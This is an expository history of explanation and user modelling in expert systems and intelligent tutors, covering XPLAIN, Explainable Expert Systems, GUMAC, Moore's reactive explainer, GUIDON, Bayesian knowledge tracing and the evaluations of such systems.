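XPLAIN could answer two of the three kinds of question that trainees had asked in 1979, about methods and about reasons. It did not address the third kind, which came from confusion over the program's wording. To answer those questions, a program would have to represent how a user's understanding of a term might differ from how the program uses it.

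XPLAIN also could not explain the Writer's checks, even though whether two conditions make each other worse is clearly a medical question. It had produced major parts of the Digitalis Advisor, but not all of it. Swartout considered the new explanations better, and a reader who compares the two replies about calcium will probably agree, but he reports no second round of trials with trainees.

### Explainable Expert Systems

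Swartout and his colleagues at the University of Southern California developed the approach further in the Explainable Expert Systems framework. Paris's final report on the project, *Explainable Expert Systems*, illustrates it with the Program Enhancement Advisor, which suggests improvements to LISP programs. One suggestion is to replace the command SETQ with SETF. If the user asks why this makes a program easier to maintain, the system answers that SETF can assign a value to any "generalized variable", while SETQ works only with simple ones.

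The framework uses definitions as well as causes to get from the general goal to this suggestion. It starts with the goal of applying changes that improve maintainability, but it has no method for doing that directly. Its domain model defines such changes as replacing a command with a more general one. The framework restates the goal in those terms, searches for changes that fit, and finds the replacement of SETQ. It records each restatement so it can explain it later.

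Since the definitions are in the model, a user can also ask the system what a generalized variable is. This partly fills the gap XPLAIN left, but a user who has misunderstood a term without realising it may never ask.

Paris concedes that some programmers will not accept that SETF makes code easier to maintain, and argues that seeing the reason is especially important for them. This is a good argument for justifications in general, because a doctor or programmer who sees the reason for a recommendation can find exactly where they disagree, instead of only being able to accept or reject it.

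The group built three small demonstration systems with the framework: the LISP adviser, one for diagnosing faults in computer networks, and one for assisting cardiologists in intensive care. Paris does not report any trial with users. More than a decade later, Lacave and Díez observed that real applications had seldom used the methods in this line of research, and that most expert systems still explained themselves less well than MYCIN. The effort required is probably part of the reason. Reworking MYCIN's rules for NEOMYCIN had taken many hours of consultation with the original authors, even without trying to supply the support.

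### Reasons the experts had not used

Swartout assumed that designers go through the necessary reasoning when they build a program, so the task is to capture it. Clancey's experience with physicians casts some doubt on this. When the MYCIN team asked them to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often could not. In other cases they answered so slowly and tentatively that Clancey concluded they were not describing steps they consciously took. The physicians had learned patterns that worked in ordinary cases, and may never have learned all the causes behind them.

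A justification obtained in this way may be false, and it doesn't record anyone's reasoning. For example, medical teachers had long told students that bacteria "eat" glucose to help them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists had since discredited this account, but Clancey still thought it was a useful memory aid. Because students can easily follow how it links the sign to the disease, it is hard to tell from a sound explanation.

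Clancey and his colleagues had originally thought of support as an objective account of why a rule was correct. By 1993 he preferred the term "design rationale", and held that people can construct any number of rationalisations for or against a rule as circumstances change. He thought a useful rationale should state what was wrong with the previous version of the model, given how people had been using it. Swartout had already made a similar proposal, that XPLAIN keep its old versions so that it could explain to a returning physician why it now made a smaller reduction for slightly low potassium than before.

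Clancey's point weakens the claim that a justification shows a rule to be true, but some justifications are still less arbitrary than others. XPLAIN's explanation of the calcium rule gives the causal link that the Writer used to produce the code, so if the link is false, a physician can find the mistake in the explanation. When an expert adds a reason for a rule already in use, that reason has no effect on how the rule runs.

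Other researchers built on this separation. Lacave and Díez describe Wick and Thompson's REX, a system that treats reasoning and explaining as different tasks. Wick and Thompson argued that people explaining how they solved a problem leave out many of their steps and sometimes add arguments they didn't use to solve it. REX therefore takes selected clues from an expert system's reasoning and uses a separate body of knowledge to construct a new explanation around them. This explanation may be easier to follow than a trace, but it is less reliable for finding faults in the original reasoning.

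### Twenty auditors

Most of these designers assumed that users would benefit from explanations. *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* notes that this belief had been widespread since MYCIN, but that there was no theory of why users would consult explanations or what they would gain from them.

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, compared traces, justifications and explanations of strategy, a division close to the one Clancey and Swartout had drawn. They asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing that provided all three. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's advice, and justifications changed their attitudes most.

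This supports the view that traces lack something users want. The participants were professionals working on tasks from their own field, which makes the result more convincing than one from students would be. But there were only 20 of them, and the system was a laboratory simulation. The study measured acceptance, and auditors who accept more advice are not necessarily better at telling good advice from bad. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply to other fields where decisions are important, depend on judgement and are hard to check, but a persuasive reason for a wrong answer would also do the most damage in those fields.

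*An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* reports that whether a system offered justifications strongly affected most of its users' opinions of it, including its ease of use, which the justifications had not changed. Users seem to have formed a better general impression of a system that gave reasons, which is different from judging the reasons themselves.

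Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, reviewed the experiments to date, most of them on knowledge-based systems. They concluded that well-designed explanations can improve users' performance and learning as well as their opinion of a system. They explained the appeal of justifications using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a claim rests on data, a general statement called a warrant connects the two, and backing shows why the warrant holds. A rule trace provides the data and the warrant, since it lists the facts about the patient and the rule that applies to them. A justification adds the backing. Gregor and Benbasat infer that explanations with adequate backing should be more persuasive and win more trust, which agrees with what Ye and Johnson found.

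They also found that people want explanations only when something looks wrong, when they are trying to learn, or when they need a particular fact to get on with the problem. Even then, people will not use an explanation if getting it takes too much effort. The experiment on variations in explanation suggests that even a little effort may be too much, since having to press a single key appeared to affect whether users looked at an explanation. MYCIN, NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN all waited for the user to type a question. Gregor and Benbasat recommend fitting explanations to the situation and either displaying them automatically, where this would not get in the way, or putting them behind a hypertext link.

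## Explanations planned for a particular user

MYCIN let physicians request a broader explanation by adding a number to the WHY command. Wallis and Shortliffe report in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* that users seldom did so, and thought that a program should work out for itself when a summary would help. They built a prototype that adjusted each explanation to its reader. Rule traces were still the standard approach at the time, as *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1981) had described.

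### Two answers about kidney stones

The prototype stored medical knowledge as a network of causes. One chain runs from hyperparathyroidism to kidney stones. In hyperparathyroidism, overactive glands in the neck release too much of a hormone that controls calcium. The hormone raises the level of cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule, which stimulates osteoclasts, the cells that break down bone. Calcium from the bone enters the blood, some passes into the urine, and stones form there.

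The system builder gave every concept in the chain a score for complexity and another for importance. Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program mentioned both ends of the chain, along with the concepts whose complexity fell between the user's rating and an upper limit 2 points higher. It also mentioned any concept whose importance was at least 2 points above the user's rating, to avoid leaving out a key idea merely because it was simple.

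| Concept | Complexity | Importance | Shown at expertise 3 | Shown at expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparathyroidism | 3 | 8 | yes (end of chain) | yes (end of chain) |
| Elevated cyclic AMP | 9 | 1 | no | no |
| Increased osteoclast activity | 8 | 1 | no | yes |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | no | yes |
| High blood calcium | 3 | 8 | yes | yes (importance) |
| Increased urinary calcium | 7 | 4 | no | yes |
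| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | no | no |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | yes (end of chain) | yes (end of chain) |

A user at level 3 who asks how hyperparathyroidism causes kidney stones is told that it causes high blood calcium, which causes the stones. If the user asks for more detail, the upper limit rises by another 2 points, which adds urinary calcium and bone breakdown. A user at level 6 gets five links instead of two, going back to the osteoclasts. When the program leaves out a concept, it links the concepts on either side directly so that the chain stays unbroken.

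Both answers are sensible, but the same rules would work less well for a user at level 9, because they would leave only cyclic AMP between the two ends of the chain. The specialist would read that elevated cyclic AMP causes kidney stones, with no mention of bone or calcium. High blood calcium would be left out because its importance score is 8 and the rule would require 11. Wallis and Shortliffe do not discuss this case, although they hoped that later versions would calculate the scores from the network instead of using numbers the builder supplied.

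The prototype was better at explaining why evidence was inconclusive. Bilirubin is a pigment that forms when red blood cells break down, and finding it in the fluid around a fetus suggests that the fetus is losing red cells. When asked why, the program explained how bilirubin passes from the blood of the fetus into the fluid. It added that the mother's blood might have entered the fluid, after an injury or an earlier test, and produced the same sign. It found these alternatives by looking up other causes of bilirubin in its network. A physician could learn much more from this than from MYCIN's certainty factors, which gave the strength of the evidence but not its other possible causes.

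A single rating of a user's knowledge is crude, since a heart specialist may know little about glands. Wallis and Shortliffe suggested that a program could rate the user separately in each area, and revise a rating when the user asked about something the rating implied they knew. They built neither feature and reported no trial with users.

### Listening to an investor

Kass and Finin (1988), in *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations*, list what a fuller user model might contain: the user's goals, plans, preferences, attitudes, abilities and beliefs. They thought a program needed such a model only when its users differed considerably in what they knew or wanted, as in investment advice, where some customers trade shares and others have never owned any. If users have similar knowledge and goals, a designer can write explanations for the whole group.

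Researchers wanted explanations to be relevant to the user's goals, convincing and understandable. Relevance depends partly on which alternatives the user has in mind. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the priest presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

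Kass and Finin name five features that make an explanation understandable:

- **Appropriateness.** The type of explanation suits the listener. Someone who knows no physics may follow a comparison between electricity and flowing water more easily than an account of the physical causes.
- **Economy.** It contains no more information, and no more words, than the listener needs.
- **Organisation.** It groups related points, avoids a mass of detail and makes its structure clear.
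- **Familiarity.** It uses terms the listener knows and leaves out steps they can supply themselves.
- **Processing requirements.** It demands little effort, both to take in the words and to infer what the speaker meant by them.

Effort largely sums up the other four. The shortest explanation is not always the best, because it can leave the listener the effort of working out most of the meaning. Kass and Finin admitted that they had no objective way to measure any of this, or to decide which of two explanations was better.

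The main practical objection to user models was the work of filling them in. Writing one by hand for each user would take too long, and people may misjudge what they know when asked. Kass and Finin proposed that the program instead "eavesdrop" on its own conversation with the user. They studied transcripts of a Philadelphia radio show where callers asked for financial advice, and derived rules for inferring what a person believes from what they say. They then wrote a program, GUMAC, to apply these rules.

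In one example, two people with the same finances each want to invest $10,000. One mentions owning a Treasury bill, a short-term loan to the US government, at 7.5% interest. GUMAC infers that he knows what Treasury bills are and that they pay interest. When the adviser asks for his yearly income, he gives his salary, his wife's salary and the return on their investments, so GUMAC also infers that he knows how to work out the total. The other investor answers the same question with "I earn $35,000". The adviser has to ask whether he is married, whether his wife works and what she earns, and GUMAC infers that he does not know these facts are relevant.

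The adviser recommends shares in growing companies to both a knowledgeable investor and a novice. The explanation for the knowledgeable investor skips the calculation of his income and focuses on the choice between types of investment. It introduces the term "debt securities" with examples he is likely to know, such as Treasury bills. The novice would get a longer explanation in instalments. It would begin with the fact that he has no dependents or large loans, and therefore few "financial obligations", defined as things he will need to pay for.

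The novice gets the longer explanation here but got the shorter one in the kidney-stone example. Both choices are defensible. Wallis and Shortliffe were deciding how deeply to explain a biological mechanism, and a beginner can do without the deeper levels. Kass and Finin were deciding how much of a calculation to spell out, and a beginner can't fill in the missing steps. So a designer can't decide whether to say more or less just from knowing that a user is a novice.

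GUMAC's inference about the novice is also shaky. He was asked about his income, and may have answered "I earn $35,000" because he took the question literally. The rule GUMAC applied allows several interpretations of such an omission, including that the user thinks the program doesn't need the information. Kass and Finin accepted that their rules would sometimes be wrong, but argued that a reasonable listener would make the same assumptions. They had not built the part of the program that would write the explanations, so the two versions above are their own illustrations. They also translated the users' English by hand into a form GUMAC could process.

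### Recovering from "Huh?"

An explanation based on a wrong guess about the user may fail, and the programs described so far could do little when it did. Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, argued that explaining requires a dialogue in which the user can ask follow-up questions and the program can clarify its explanations. Moore and Paris (1992), in *Exploiting user feedback to compensate for the unreliability of user models*, added that no program can count on having a complete and correct model of the user.

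People can explain things without a complete model of what the listener knows. Johanna Moore recorded a teacher helping a student with a programming assignment. When the student responded only with "Oh... uh... uh...", the teacher offered another way to solve the problem. A teacher who knew exactly what the student understood would have given the fuller explanation at the start.

Moore and her colleagues built their explainer for the Explainable Expert Systems framework. Their published example is again the LISP adviser's suggestion to replace SETQ with SETF. A user has supplied a program and asked for help making it more readable and easier to maintain. The adviser starts with a short list of concepts it assumes every user knows. It then scans the user's program, finds the commands SETQ, CAR and CDR, and adds them to the user model.

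When the user asks why SETF is better, the explainer starts with the goal of persuading them to make the change. It searches a library of strategies, each described by the effect it can achieve and the conditions under which it applies. One strategy is to connect an action to something the user already wants. The framework's record of how it built the adviser contains six goals that the change serves, ranging from very specific ones to improving the program in general. The explainer selects maintainability because the user has asked for it. It then divides the task into smaller goals until each one corresponds to a sentence or part of a sentence.

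The explainer needs the term "generalized variable" to describe what SETF does, but the term is not in the user model. In verbose mode, the explainer would define it immediately. In the terse mode used here, it assumes that the user knows the term, records this assumption in its plan for the text, and explains how SETF and SETQ differ without defining the term.

The user types "Huh?". The explainer checks its plan for possible problems, finds that it assumed the user knew what a generalized variable is, and adopts the new goal of teaching the user that concept. It could say what class of thing a generalized variable belongs to, work up to the idea from a simpler one, or give examples. The explainer scores these strategies partly by how many concepts they use that the user already knows. Working up from a simpler idea uses four, and each of the others uses two. The explainer therefore begins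 with simple variables, which are storage locations named by symbols, and extends the idea to locations that other commands can name.

The user types "Huh?" again. This time the plan contains no doubtful assumption, so the explainer infers that the definition itself has failed. Its rule for such cases is to try examples next. The examples are CAR and CDR, commands that retrieve the two halves of a pair of values. Each half counts as a generalized variable. The user's program contains both commands, so they are probably familiar.

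The program has produced two relevant clarifications even though the user has not said what was confusing. It could also have recovered from a worse mistake, such as the user model wrongly listing "generalized variable" as known. There would then have been no assumption to find, so the explainer would have tried to plan the whole explanation again. If it had run out of strategies, it would have displayed a menu of questions, including "What is a generalized variable?".

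The explainer could still trace a user's confusion only to assumptions it had recorded. The first explanation also defined a change that improves maintainability as one "whose right-hand side's use is more general than its left-hand side's use". Many readers would stumble over that phrase before they reached the generalized variables. The explainer had not recorded an assumption that the user could follow the phrase, so it could not identify the phrase as a possible source of confusion. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991), published a year earlier, gives a version of the explanation without the phrase. That version only contrasts the two commands and defines the unfamiliar term, and it is much easier to read.

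The plan also helped with ambiguous questions. In a longer version of the dialogue, which Paris gives in the final report on the framework, the user asks "Why?" twice in a row. Most people would take the second "Why?" to be about the last thing said. The explainer could look this up in the plan, so it explained why replacing SETQ improves maintainability. MYCIN would have moved up to the next goal and explained why it was trying to make the program easier to maintain, which the user had asked for in the first place.

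*Pointing* (Moore and Swartout, 1990) let users ask something more precise than "Huh?" by pointing at part of the text and choosing a question about it from a menu. The program then didn't have to work out what the user's words referred to, which is difficult. Alison Cawsey's EDGE, which taught users about electrical circuits, paused after every sentence so that they could interrupt. If it was going to cover the point later, it could say so and carry on. Moore and Paris thought this suited a tutor with a syllabus to get through, but not an adviser, which should explain only when asked.

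### Two people at a photocopier

"Huh?" helps only users who realise they have not understood. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman had already shown how long a misunderstanding between people and a machine can go unnoticed. For her book *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she filmed people using a photocopier with a computerised help system at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The system worked out a plan from what users told it about the job. It then tracked their progress by the actions it could detect, such as button presses, and displayed instructions for the next step.

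The users worked in pairs, so they talked about what they were doing and what puzzled them, but the machine could not hear them. It could detect button presses, but not what the users expected to happen. When an instruction reappeared, users could not always tell whether to repeat the step for the next page or whether they had made a mistake the first time. Suchman argued that people use plans as a resource and improvise as circumstances change. An action that fits a program's plan is therefore weak evidence that the user is following that plan.

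This criticism applies strongly to GUMAC, which drew firm conclusions from whatever its users happened to say. It applies less to the reactive explainer, whose designers expected its guesses to fail and gave users a way to object. But Moore and Paris suggested that if a program explains a concept and the user asks nothing more about it, the program can record that the user knows it. A user who confidently misunderstood the explanation would also ask nothing more. Moore and Paris recognised that they did not know how to interpret such behaviour, and called for studies of what a program should conclude from it.

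### Does tailoring work?

Moore and Paris do not report testing the explainer with users. Moore later ran experiments with Giuseppe Carenini on a different kind of text, the evaluative argument, which tries to convince someone that a thing is good or bad. According to argumentation theory, such an argument should be based on the listener's values, so Carenini and Moore's program, GEA, used a model of each person's preferences. These are a different part of the user model from the person's knowledge.

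Carenini and Moore tested the effect of length in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Argument Conciseness on Argument Effectiveness* and the effect of tailoring in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of User Tailoring on Evaluative Argument* (2001). In *Generating and evaluating evaluative arguments* (2006), they report that conciseness significantly affected how effective an argument was, but that the experiment only marginally confirmed that tailoring helped. They add that independent tests by other researchers had since further supported tailoring.

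This modestly supports an idea that had guided research for two decades. But it also slightly weakens the case for user models, because a designer can shorten an argument for everybody without modelling anybody. The experiments have little bearing on the kidney-stone program or the LISP adviser, though, since both adapted their explanations to what users knew rather than what they preferred.

The measure of success was also persuasion. In *Evaluating User-Tailored Evaluative Arguments*, Carenini argues that effective persuasion can mean different things in different settings, and that researchers should test persuasive programs thoroughly before anyone relies on them. As with Ye and Johnson's auditors, greater acceptance need not mean better decisions, and tailoring may widen the gap between the two. A program that knows what a buyer cares about can choose the points most likely to persuade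 them, which may not be the points that would most help them decide.

### The migraine system

Moore and Paris use a doctor's explanation of migraine treatment to show how people define a term when they need it. The doctor recommends taking a drug "prophylactically" and immediately adds that this means preventing the headache before it starts. The explainer handled new terms the same way. Moore also helped design a system at the University of Pittsburgh that explained migraine to patients, in a group that included Bruce Buchanan, a veteran of the MYCIN project, and the anthropologist Diana Forsythe.

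The system collected a patient's history and produced an information sheet about their condition and treatment. Patients could select parts of the text to ask further questions. Before the team built it, fieldworkers observed consultations and interviewed people with migraine. Such research was rare in this field, so the system is a poor example of designers ignoring their users.

Forsythe nevertheless criticised the result in her article *New Bottles, Old Wine* (1996). She argued that the system still reflected doctors' assumptions about what patients ought to know. It treated the doctor's diagnosis as settled and offered mainly medical facts, although patients also wanted help living with migraine day to day. The designers had hoped to give patients more power, but she thought the system might instead strengthen their doctors' authority. In her view, the team had decided what counted as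 relevant knowledge when it first defined the problem, and fieldwork done within that definition could not correct that decision.

The user model in the LISP adviser shows how a design can unintentionally exclude such concerns. Moore and Paris assumed that the user's knowledge and goals were a subset of those represented in the program. Such a model can record that a patient has not heard of a drug, but it cannot record that the patient wants to know how to explain a migraine to an employer if the knowledge base contains nothing on that subject. Asking "Huh?" would not help either, because the program could only rephrase or expand on what it already contained. The explanation strategies add to the problem because the group derived them from recordings of people giving explanations, and a strategy copied from a doctor is likely to reflect the doctor's sense of what matters.

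The designers' approach has much in its favour. Doctors often have too little time to explain a diagnosis or the effects of a drug, and a patient who goes home without that information is worse off, even if they also wanted to know other things. Medical facts are also easier for a specialist to check than advice about work or family life. A program that encouraged patients to doubt their diagnosis could harm them if the diagnosis was right. Forsythe criticised the choices behind the design but did not measure whether patients found the sheets useful. Patients might well have welcomed the system and still had questions it could not answer.

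## Tutors that inferred what a student believed

Kass and Finin's GUMAC had to infer what investors knew from their passing remarks. A tutoring program has an easier job because it can set a problem it has already solved and compare the student's answer with its own. From 1970 onwards, researchers used this advantage to build user models of students, known as student models. In *Student Modelling*, VanLehn (1987) counted about 20 programs that had one.

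VanLehn likens inferring a student's beliefs to medical diagnosis, because the tutor can observe only what the student does. A tutor could use these inferences to decide when to start a new topic, when to interrupt with advice, which problem to set next, or which concepts it could assume the student knew when explaining something.

### Missing rules and wrong rules

The most common kind of student model was the overlay, in which the tutor held the rules an expert would use and marked which of them the student seemed to know, sometimes with a weight from −1 for ignorance to 1 for mastery. An overlay can record that a child hasn't learned to borrow in subtraction, but it can't represent a wrong method the child has learned instead.

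Designers represented wrong methods with a bug library, a list of mistakes that students make. On 283 − 119, a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger gets 176 instead of 164. If the library contains this faulty rule, the tutor can run it, get 176 too, and conclude that the child is probably using it. Burton and Brown's program Debuggy had a library of 104 subtraction bugs, compiled by analysing several thousand tests by hand. VanLehn warns that if a student's bug is missing from the library, the program will try to account for the mistake with a combination of the bugs it does have, and may get the diagnosis completely wrong.

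Langley and Ohlsson's ACM instead built bugs from smaller parts. Each bug was a rule with one of A possible actions and a condition that could combine any of P simple tests, which allows about A × 2^P different bugs. Ten tests and five actions would give 5,120. The designers still had to supply the right parts, though a short list of parts may be easier to complete than a long list of bugs.

Even with a complete library, an answer may fit more than one bug. A child who answers 38 to 50 − 28 may be subtracting the smaller digit from the larger, or may believe that taking a number from zero leaves that number. The tutor needs another problem to tell which. On 283 − 119, for example, the belief about zero doesn't affect the answer, while the other rule still produces 176.

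A tutor can often avoid such doubts by following each step of the solution, a method called model tracing. Suppose a student is solving 3x + 4 = 19. A next line of 3x = 15 matches the correct rule of subtracting 4 from both sides. A next line of 3x = 23 matches the wrong rule of moving the 4 across without changing its sign, and the tutor can respond before the student builds on the mistake.

John Anderson's LISP Tutor, which taught programming, tracked students' goals and strategies as well as their code by having them choose all three from menus. PROUST, a tutor for the language Pascal, analysed only the first complete program a student submitted, so it had to reconstruct the student's thinking from that. The LISP Tutor's approach depended on the assumption that its menus did not interfere with how students thought, which is questionable because a menu of strategies can suggest one that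 the student would not have considered.

### SCHOLAR, WHY and the causes of rain

SCHOLAR, a tutor from 1970, taught geography, although Mueller and colleagues write that it discussed the causes of rainfall with students. Naval Research Reviews (1971) printed a dialogue dated 30 April 1970 in which the program offers to help a student review the geography of South America. In one question, the student has to complete "Paraguay is located in" by choosing from Venezuela, the Uruguay River, Europe and South America. Sokolnicki (1991), in *Towards knowledge-based tutors*, also gives SCHOLAR's subject as geography.

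The rainfall dialogues belong to WHY, a later tutor from the same company, Bolt Beranek and Newman. *Diagnosing Students' Misconceptions in Causal Models* (Stevens, Collins and Goldin, 1978) describes its first version. WHY represented heavy rainfall as a sequence in which water evaporates, the air mass moves, the air cools and rain falls, and it divided some of these steps into more detailed ones. If a student named a cause several steps back, the program asked for the steps in between. If a student named a factor that wasn't necessary, the program turned it into a general rule and asked whether the rule was true.

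Mueller and colleagues use the rainfall tutor as an example of a program that inferred the argument behind a student's answer instead of just marking it right or wrong. The first version of the tutor, whose correct name is WHY, only partly fits this description. It could detect missing steps, but its designers report that it usually corrected the surface error and missed the misconception behind it.

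To identify those misconceptions, the designers gave eight people a questionnaire with 32 questions about heavy rainfall. They found 16 bugs in the answers. One of the two most common, shared by six of the eight people, was the belief that air cools by touching something cold. It appeared in answers claiming that cold air masses cool warm ones when they collide, that winds cool the air, and that cold mountains cause condensation. The cooling that matters for heavy rain happens when air has to rise, which makes it expand and lose energy. A tutor that corrected only the remark about mountains would probably not correct the same belief about winds.

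The 16 bugs accounted for 58% of the wrong or missing answers, or 72% of the wrong answers alone. This is a good result for such a short list, but the designers drew up the list from the same answers, so the figures do not show how well it would fit new students.

### Working back from three bacteria

GUIDON used an overlay to teach from MYCIN's rules, which by then numbered about 450. *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* (Clancey, 1979) describes how the student played a physician and worked through a case that MYCIN had already solved. As the student asked for facts about the patient, GUIDON ran MYCIN's rules on the same facts, so it always had a record of what MYCIN would have concluded by that point. About 200 separate teaching rules controlled the dialogue and updated the student model.

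In one case, the patient has meningitis and serious burns. The student suggests that the bacteria responsible may be *Diplococcus*, *Pseudomonas* and *Neisseria*. GUIDON then works backwards to find which of MYCIN's rules could have led the student to these suggestions.

Three rules point to *Pseudomonas*. One depends on the burns, another on a low white blood cell count, and a third on the patient having caught the infection in hospital. The last two also point to *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, which the student did not mention. GUIDON therefore infers that the student was thinking of the burns.

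GUIDON expresses this inference with MYCIN's certainty factors. It sets its belief that the student considered the cell-count rule at −0.70, and does the same for the hospital rule. It raises its belief that the student considered the burns rule by 0.40, because no other rule now explains why the student named *Pseudomonas*. The student also doesn't seem to have used any rule that mentions the hospital, so GUIDON counts a further −0.30 against each of those rules. If it combines the −0.70 and −0.30 as MYCIN would, its belief that the student considered the hospital rule comes to −0.79. Clancey chose the numbers himself and thought their exact values unimportant.

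The patient's age is evidence for both *Diplococcus* and *Neisseria*, but another rule counts against *Neisseria* because of where the patient caught the infection and which diseases the patient had been exposed to. GUIDON infers that the student knows the age rule but has overlooked the other one. It asks whether the overlooked facts support *Neisseria*, and when the student says no, it confirms that they are a good reason to rule out *Neisseria*. It then asks which facts suggest *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*. When the student asks for help, GUIDON offers a list of facts, all from rules MYCIN had applied, so a wrong choice reveals something about what the student misunderstands.

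This reverses the rule trace by using MYCIN's rules to explain the student's conclusion instead of the program's. It is much more informative than a mark out of three, but it assumes that the student used those rules to reach the conclusion. In Clancey's example, the student had just read a textbook passage about burned patients with meningitis that mentioned several organisms, and could have remembered a name from it.

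### A reasonable hypothesis, rejected

Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, describes a later session that went badly wrong as a pivotal example. The student proposed *Neisseria* and gave the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON replied that this age was not evidence for *Neisseria*. Clancey was surprised, because MYCIN had a rule that counted an age between 15 and 55 as evidence for it.

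That rule had other conditions, and MYCIN did not yet have the information to check them all. Because it worked from the general to the specific, it had to establish bacterial meningitis before it could consider any organism. The student had seen some tentative signs of meningitis and was already considering an organism. Until MYCIN reached the same point, GUIDON would have rejected any reason the student gave.

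This kind of overlay can record which of the expert's rules a student knows, but not whether the student applies them in a different order. GUIDON therefore treated a sensible guess as an error. This was worse than failing to recognise the student's reasoning, because a student who trusted the tutor would have wrongly concluded that the patient's age was irrelevant.

GUIDON also could not identify which condition in a rule was the medical evidence. Age is evidence for *Neisseria*, but the age condition in MYCIN's alcoholism rule only screens out children. Clancey concluded that, to respond properly, a tutor would need an explicit link between age and *Neisseria* and a separate account of why someone might think of *Neisseria* so early. This was one of the problems that led him to build NEOMYCIN.

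### A probability for each skill

At Carnegie Mellon University, Anderson's group developed the LISP Tutor's approach into a family of cognitive tutors. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) describes these as problem-solving environments built around a model of the knowledge students are acquiring. The tutors use model tracing to follow the student through a problem, and Bayesian knowledge tracing to estimate from a series of problems whether the student has learned each rule.

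The method treats a rule as either known or unknown and stores the probability, L, that the student knows it. It also needs the probability of a slip, s, which is a wrong answer from a student who knows the rule, and the probability of a lucky guess, g, from one who doesn't. After a correct answer, Bayes' theorem gives a new probability:

L′ = L(1 − s) / [L(1 − s) + (1 − L)g]

The student may also learn the rule from the problem itself. If the probability of this is t, the final estimate is:

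L″ = L′ + (1 − L′)t

Suppose L starts at 0.4, with a slip rate of 0.1, a guess rate of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.3. The probability that the student knows the rule and answers correctly is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The probability that the student doesn't know it but guesses correctly is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. A correct answer therefore raises L to 0.36/0.48 = 0.75, and the chance of learning then raises it to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.825.

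A second correct answer would raise the estimate to about 0.97, above the 0.95 that cognitive tutors have commonly treated as mastery. If the first answer had been wrong, the estimate would have fallen to 0.08, then risen to 0.35 after the allowance for learning. The estimate depends heavily on the rates. On a true-or-false question, where the guess rate is 0.5, the first correct answer would raise it to only 0.68.

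Mueller and colleagues would not count this as a model of a student's reasoning, because they dismiss such student models as "just equations" that contain nothing like knowledge or meaning. VanLehn similarly distinguishes student models in intelligent tutors, which can solve the same problems as the student and so predict the student's answers, from older teaching programs, which could at best predict the chance of a correct answer.

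The objection applies to the equations, because the figure of 0.825 doesn't show what a student who doesn't know the rule believes instead. It applies less to cognitive tutors as a whole, because the rules they use for model tracing can solve the problems and can include common mistakes. The equations only track how well the student has learned those rules.

### What the trials tested

The most striking results came from SHERLOCK, which taught US Air Force technicians to find faults in the equipment that tests aircraft electronics. Their workshops had to get planes flying again quickly, so the most experienced people usually handled the difficult repairs and trainees got little practice. SHERLOCK let trainees work on simulated faults. For each problem, it stored the moves that experts and novices might make and gave hints that became more explicit if the first one didn't help.

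Mueller and colleagues summarise an evaluation of SHERLOCK that Sherrie Gott reported in 1995. On a test after training with the tutor, apprentices with three years' experience outperformed technicians with ten or more. For finding difficult and unusual faults, about 25 hours of training was worth four years on the job. The evaluation also compared trained apprentices with a control group and tested whether their skills transferred to a different system.

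This is weak evidence for the value of user models, although Mueller and colleagues present it as support. Gott credited the realistic setting and learning by doing. A simulator that posed the same faults without a student model might have produced much of the gain, and comparing SHERLOCK with ordinary job experience can't show how much.

Tests of cognitive tutors have the same limitation. In an early trial of the LISP Tutor, beginners who used it finished a set of exercises in 15 hours, compared with 26.5 hours for students working alone and 11.4 hours for those with a human tutor. All three groups did about equally well on the final test. In Pittsburgh high schools in 1993–94, classes with an algebra tutor scored about 15% higher than comparison classes on standardised tests. Those classes also used a new curriculum based on real-world problems, so the tutor may not have caused the whole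 difference.

A much larger trial, reported in 2014, had less favourable results. John Pane and colleagues at the research organisation RAND randomly assigned nearly 150 US schools either to a course that included the algebra tutor or to their usual teaching. They found no clear benefit in the first year. In the second year, high-school students gained about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 58th percentile.

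Across 45 evaluations of intelligent tutors, the average gain over conventional teaching was 0.60 standard deviations, roughly a move from the 50th to the 73rd percentile. Eight evaluations found gains of at least 1.00 standard deviations, while six found effects close to zero or negative. In five of those six, the test poorly matched what the tutor was meant to teach. These figures are for whole tutors, which also gave students more practice and immediate feedback, so they don't isolate the effect of inferring what a student believed.

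In *Studies of diagnosis and remediation with high school algebra students*, Sleeman, Kelly and colleagues (1989) tested the diagnosis more directly. Some students received help aimed at the particular errors they had made, while others were taught the correct method again. Both kinds of help were better than none, but addressing the diagnosed error was not clearly better than reteaching.

This result is a serious problem for bug libraries, since a tutor doesn't need to know which mistake a student made if it will give the same lesson regardless. The result is limited, though, because human tutors gave the help and the lessons were about procedures for solving equations. A student who believes that mountains cool the air by touching it may need to hear why that is wrong, because they could easily fit a correct account of rising air around that belief. The algebra studies can't show whether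 such students need that explanation.

### Self's way round the problem

John Self, a British researcher who had worked on student models since the 1970s, took up these difficulties in *Bypassing the Intractable Problem of Student Modelling* (1988). A complete student model, he argued, would have to cover so much, from plans and memories to differences between individuals, that building one would mean solving most of cognitive science. He did not conclude that designers should give up on student models. He thought that a tutor could be useful with a much less complete one, and suggested four ways to manage:

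- Design the tutor so that students tell it what it needs to know, instead of making it guess.
- Diagnose only those problems that the tutor can do something about.
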